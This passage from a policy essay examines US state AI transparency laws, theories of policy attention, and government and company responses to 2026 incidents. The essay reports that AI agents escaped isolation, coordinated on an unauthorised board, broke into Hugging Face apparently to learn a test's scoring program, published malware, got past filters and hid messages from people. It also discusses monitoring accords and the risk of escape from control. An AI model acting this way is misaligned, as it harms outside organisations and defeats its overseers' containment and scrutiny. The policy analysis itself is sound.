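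A strict state law might also provoke Congress to ban state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. If signing SB 1047 had made such a ban 20 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would have been 0.2 × 15 = 3 basis points, half the earlier estimate of the benefit from the bill's extra provisions. At 40 percentage points, the veto would have done no harm on balance. Nobody knows how Congress would have reacted, but the House passed its ten-year ban even though Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the bill that the industry feared most.

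### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of transparency laws see them as the basis for stronger rules. They expect officials to learn what developers are doing, employees to speak up, and legislators to add duties once they know where the problems are. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* stresses that governments need to hear about critical incidents. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The supporters' best evidence is Illinois, where legislators took most of California's text and added the audits that California had dropped.

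Critics reply that the laws mostly require what the leading companies were doing anyway. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers already published safety frameworks, although it found their reporting inconsistent. The laws could still affect a developer that had published little, or stop a company from quietly abandoning its framework under pressure from competitors. But a company that has decided to take a large risk openly would only have to revise its framework to allow it.

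The critics have better evidence from New York than from California. New York's legislature had passed a broader bill, and Governor Hochul used California's SB 53 as the model for narrowing it. SB 53 was therefore closer to an upper limit for New York, although it was a starting point for Illinois. Two states are too few to show which effect is more common, and Hochul might have weakened the bill even without another law to copy.

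At the signing in Illinois, House sponsor Daniel Didech compared the bill to the safeguards governments developed for cars and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. Aviation regulators, however, can ground an aircraft they consider unsafe, while none of the three states can keep a model off the market just because officials think it is too dangerous.

The compliance cost is small for companies this large. Political effort is scarcer, and advocates who worked for two years on SB 1047 and SB 53 might have achieved more by opposing federal preemption or working on export controls. Whether they would have depends partly on whether legislators now strengthen the laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers, but the requirement doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

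Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must also publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are confidential, so the first summary may be the public's first sign of whether the break-ins of 2026 led to any reports. If it shows no incidents for the year, either the developers failed to report the break-ins or the law didn't require them to. If the law didn't require it, legislators could fix that by restoring a few lines from SB 1047.

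## What moves government attention to AI, and does attention reduce risk?

Legislators, presidents and ministers can work on only a few subjects at a time, so legislators are more likely to strengthen a law such as SB 53 when AI is in the news. Many governments made the dangers of AI a priority in 2023, gave them less priority in 2025 as leaders turned to investment, and treated them as urgent again in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations.

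### Theories of attention

After interviewing health and transport specialists in Washington in the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. A major change becomes possible when all three line up, for example when an accident happens while experts have a proposal ready and the president is sympathetic. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Because windows close quickly, officials tend to adopt proposals that already exist. If he is right, governments alarmed about AI will mostly use ideas worked out before the alarm.

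Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find which disasters change what governments work on. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such events had more influence when organised groups were ready to press for new measures, as seismologists and engineers were after earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby. AI has plenty of organised groups, so by this theory a harmful AI incident should visibly change what governments discuss.

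In a 1972 essay on environmental concern, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. In his issue-attention cycle, the public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution. People then learn how much a solution would cost and who benefits from things as they are, and gradually lose interest. But Downs thought agencies and programmes founded during the alarm usually outlive it. If AI follows his cycle, interest in safety should fall once people see that safety means slower product development or less investment, and the lasting effects should come mostly from new institutions.

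### 2023: a product and a statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people saw for themselves what a language model could do. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but none of the leading companies did. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Summit eight days later. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

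| What governments did | Binding on developers? | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| The White House obtained safety promises from leading companies | No | Still in place |
| Biden signed his order on AI safety | Yes, a duty to report test results | In force, but Trump repealed it two months later |
| Countries signed the Bletchley declaration | No | A second summit had met in Seoul |
| Britain and the United States founded testing institutes | No | Both at work |
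| Summit countries backed an international scientific report on AI safety | No | Interim version out, full version in preparation |
| The European Union added general-purpose models to its AI Act | Yes | Law in force, with these duties to start in August 2025 |

These events fit Kingdon's theory better than Birkland's. No disaster had happened, but legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to the AI law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Those rules are the only measure in the table that still binds developers. Downs's prediction also held, since the two institutes have outlasted Biden's order.

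Voluntary promises sometimes become law later. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Sixteen months later, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish such frameworks. So a forecaster who judged the 2023 summit after one year would probably have underestimated its effect.

### 2025: investment and competition

The next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was mostly about economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion across the European Union. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. That week, the Commission also dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

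No AI disaster had followed the warnings of 2023, and three weeks before the summit the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. It was therefore easier for leaders to see what they might lose by being cautious than what harm caution might prevent, which is how Downs explains a loss of interest.

Most of these changes lasted at least a year. Companies kept increasing their spending on data centres, the European Commission did not revive the liability law, and India held the next summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026.

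While national leaders were talking about investment, the European duties on general-purpose models took effect and the governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lawmakers had started work on all three earlier. Because laws take long to pass, the attention of presidents and prime ministers in a given year is a poor guide to how many binding rules appear that year.

### 2026: the break-ins

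Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

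On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into three organisations, in some cases as early as April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI's agents also hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

The companies themselves made the first substantial changes. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, both because of the break-in and because it feared that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several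 weeks. After an agent got past internet filters on 20 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These measures did not delay OpenAI for long. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was public by December.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind anyone? |
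|---|---|---|
| July | Over 1,300 employees of frontier developers ask the US government to help slow the whole industry deliberately | No |
| August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training and testing | No |
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No enforcement |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
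| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | No company |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announces its own AI task force | Guides prosecutors, adds no duties for developers |
| 18–19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly agree that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | No, and not in writing |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories accept dates for audits and controls | No |

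Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". A board committee at each company is to review the outside auditors' findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the text leaves open the possibility of making the companies' promises law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

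The December meeting made the accord more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to announce a process by 31 December for monitoring whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Such monitoring might have caught the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening. The benefit depends on how demanding the standards are, and the companies have an interest in making them easy to meet.

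Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report should be due around the start of February 2027. The part of its work most relevant to loss of control may be a review of how the government learns about AI breaches and hacks. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the review will consider how to improve the response under existing legal powers, so it is less likely to request new ones.

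The Justice Department's task force has a narrower purpose. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, quotes a memorandum of 13 October that directs the task force against foreign states, criminal organisations and others who misuse AI. Prosecutions may deter misuse, but they would do little about a model that acts without anyone's instructions.

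### Talking to China

The United States and China described their September agreement in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments promising a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a communication channel for incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts still valued the new channels.

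The break-ins made it easier to imagine American AI agents entering a Chinese power company's network during a test and officials in Beijing taking it for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington through the channel could prevent retaliation if the Americans already knew about the intrusion and the Chinese believed them. OpenAI took days to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is a long time in a military crisis. An investor interviewed for The Straits Times' article asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

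According to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement might lower the risk of an accidental war, but neither side can check whether the other follows it, and it does not cover the companies that train frontier models.

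### How much of this did the incidents cause?

Some of the steps that followed the break-ins had begun before them. South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, that Beijing had confirmed a formal AI dialogue with the United States. The Washington research institute CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time that the American government had issued no similar statement. The break-ins may therefore have helped persuade Washington to commit publicly, and may explain the channel for incidents, but they did not start the talks.

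Similarly, Trump had signed his order on early access to models on 2 June, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's audit law five days before the attack began. The Justice Department's new task force absorbed one that the attorney general had announced in January. The companies' pauses, the White House accord and the review of incident reporting are more plausible effects of the incidents. They also fit Kingdon's theory. SB 1047 had included outside audits two years earlier, so the accord's drafters did not have to invent them.

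### What voters thought and what they voted on

Two thirds of American voters in the November elections thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. CBS News' exit poll found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Large majorities, including in rural areas, opposed having one built in their community.

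This concern seldom decided how people voted. When CBS News (2026) asked voters to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre nearby, but they still mostly voted Republican.

A small number of votes can still matter. Suppose 67 of every 100 voters expect AI to do more harm than good, but only three would switch parties over it, two in one direction and one in the other. The gap between the parties would then change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. These numbers are illustrative, and the exit polls do not measure how many people switched for this reason.

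The answers about harm also don't show what kind of harm voters had in mind. CBS News polling earlier in the year suggested that much of the opposition to data centres came from worry about the environment and local resources. A politician can respond to these voters by restricting construction, without doing anything about how companies test or contain their models.

### The case that warning shots reduce risk

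An incident can change minds in both parties, in rival governments and inside companies within the same few weeks, while an election changes who governs one country. In 2026 the accord brought together an administration that disliked regulation and companies that disagreed about how much regulation they wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic even paused, giving up some training time while racing competitors, though no law required them to and no plausible result in a House election could have made them do it.

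Public alarm might also make much stronger measures possible. VOA reported that in late November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay about losing control of superintelligence, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Few members of Congress go that far, but even a small increase in the chance of such a measure could reduce risk more than a modest law would. Suppose an incident raises the chance of verified limits on training in both the United States and China from 1% to 4%, and the limits would lower the risk of catastrophe by 300 basis points. The incident then lowers the risk by 0.03 × 300 = 9 basis points, compared with the illustrative 6 basis points for the provisions that California lost with SB 1047.

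The lack of binding rules by December 2026 is only weak evidence against this argument, because only five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face and the Congress elected in November had not yet met. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989, Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, although it had debated such a law for years. The commission on Three Mile Island took seven months just to report.

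### The case that attention is wasted or does harm

Politicians can pay attention to AI without paying attention to loss of control. Miller and colleagues describe how Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere won after campaigning on unease about data centres. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wants the new majority to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Valerie Foushee, whom the safety group Public First supported, promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency. A new Congress could pass several popular bills on these subjects and barely affect the risk of catastrophe.

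Officials also divide their attention between safety and rivalry with China. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Trump put American leadership ahead of protecting the public when he announced the Force. In November, the administration moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips by law, while the White House accord was still voluntary. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

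Alarm about AI can cancel its own benefit if it makes a race worse. Suppose the incident in the calculation above also makes an all-out race with China five percentage points more likely, and such a race would add 200 basis points of risk. That adds 10 basis points, slightly more than the 9 the incident removed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", which suggests even the 4% may be too high. But Miller and colleagues also quote a Republican lobbyist who thought the message of beating China had failed with voters, so leaders may gain less from a race than they expect.

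The attention may also fade. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it carefully. If there is no other incident in 2027, companies will have more reason to complain about the cost of audits, and voters will have less reason to care whether they happen. Downs's theory suggests that the parts of the 2026 response most likely to survive are those with staff, budgets and legal duties, and most of the steps so far have none of these. The Justice Department's task force has staff, but it deals mainly with misuse.

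Waiting for another incident would be dangerous. The next one could itself kill many people, and an AI system that could escape control for good might also be capable enough to avoid the clumsy failures that alert people. If Kingdon is right, there will be little time to write a bill after the next incident, so someone who wants to reduce the risk should have a workable one ready beforehand. Legislators could start from several existing American proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill.

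### When an incident makes a forecaster more worried

Forecasters disagreed before 2026 about whether warning shots would raise or lower their estimates of AI risk. One forecaster who published a detailed calculation in 2025 has since revised it, raising some estimates and lowering others. The forecaster's overall estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity rose from 3.38% to 17.42%.

The calculation starts from 11 claims that would each give some reason to expect a good outcome, such as artificial general intelligence being far away. Combining their probabilities gives a 42.22% chance of catastrophe, up from 37.5% a year earlier. The forecaster became less confident that intelligent systems will behave morally, because AI agents had hacked outsiders and hidden messages from people while admitting that this was wrong. But the forecaster raised the probability that people could identify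 and stop a dangerous system to 30%, because governments and companies had responded to the incidents and the danger now seemed likely to appear gradually.

The forecaster then averaged this result with the view of superforecasters, whose median estimate was 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Most of the rise comes from this change of method. In 2025 the forecaster lowered the initial result more than tenfold, and now considers that a mistake. Applying the new method to the old figure of 37.5% gives 15.5%, so the past year's evidence accounts for only about 2 points of the 14-point rise. The average also mixes different outcomes, because the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. The revision is therefore poor evidence of how much the incidents should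 change anyone's estimate, but it shows that one person can find the technology more frightening and the response more encouraging at the same time.

To separate the two changes, suppose a catastrophe happens if an AI system tries to escape control and people fail to stop it.

| | Chance that a system tries | Chance that people fail to stop it | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimate before the incident | 20% | 50% | 10% |
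| After the incident, if nobody responds | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| After the incident, with a better response | 30% | 40% | 12% |

The incident reveals that such attempts are more likely than the forecaster had thought, which raises her estimate of the risk from 10% to 15%. The response then lowers it to 12%. Her estimate is still higher than before the incident, but the risk would have been 15% if the incident had never come to light. Her estimate would return to 10% only if people cut their chance of failure to 33%, though any reduction below 50% would make them safer.
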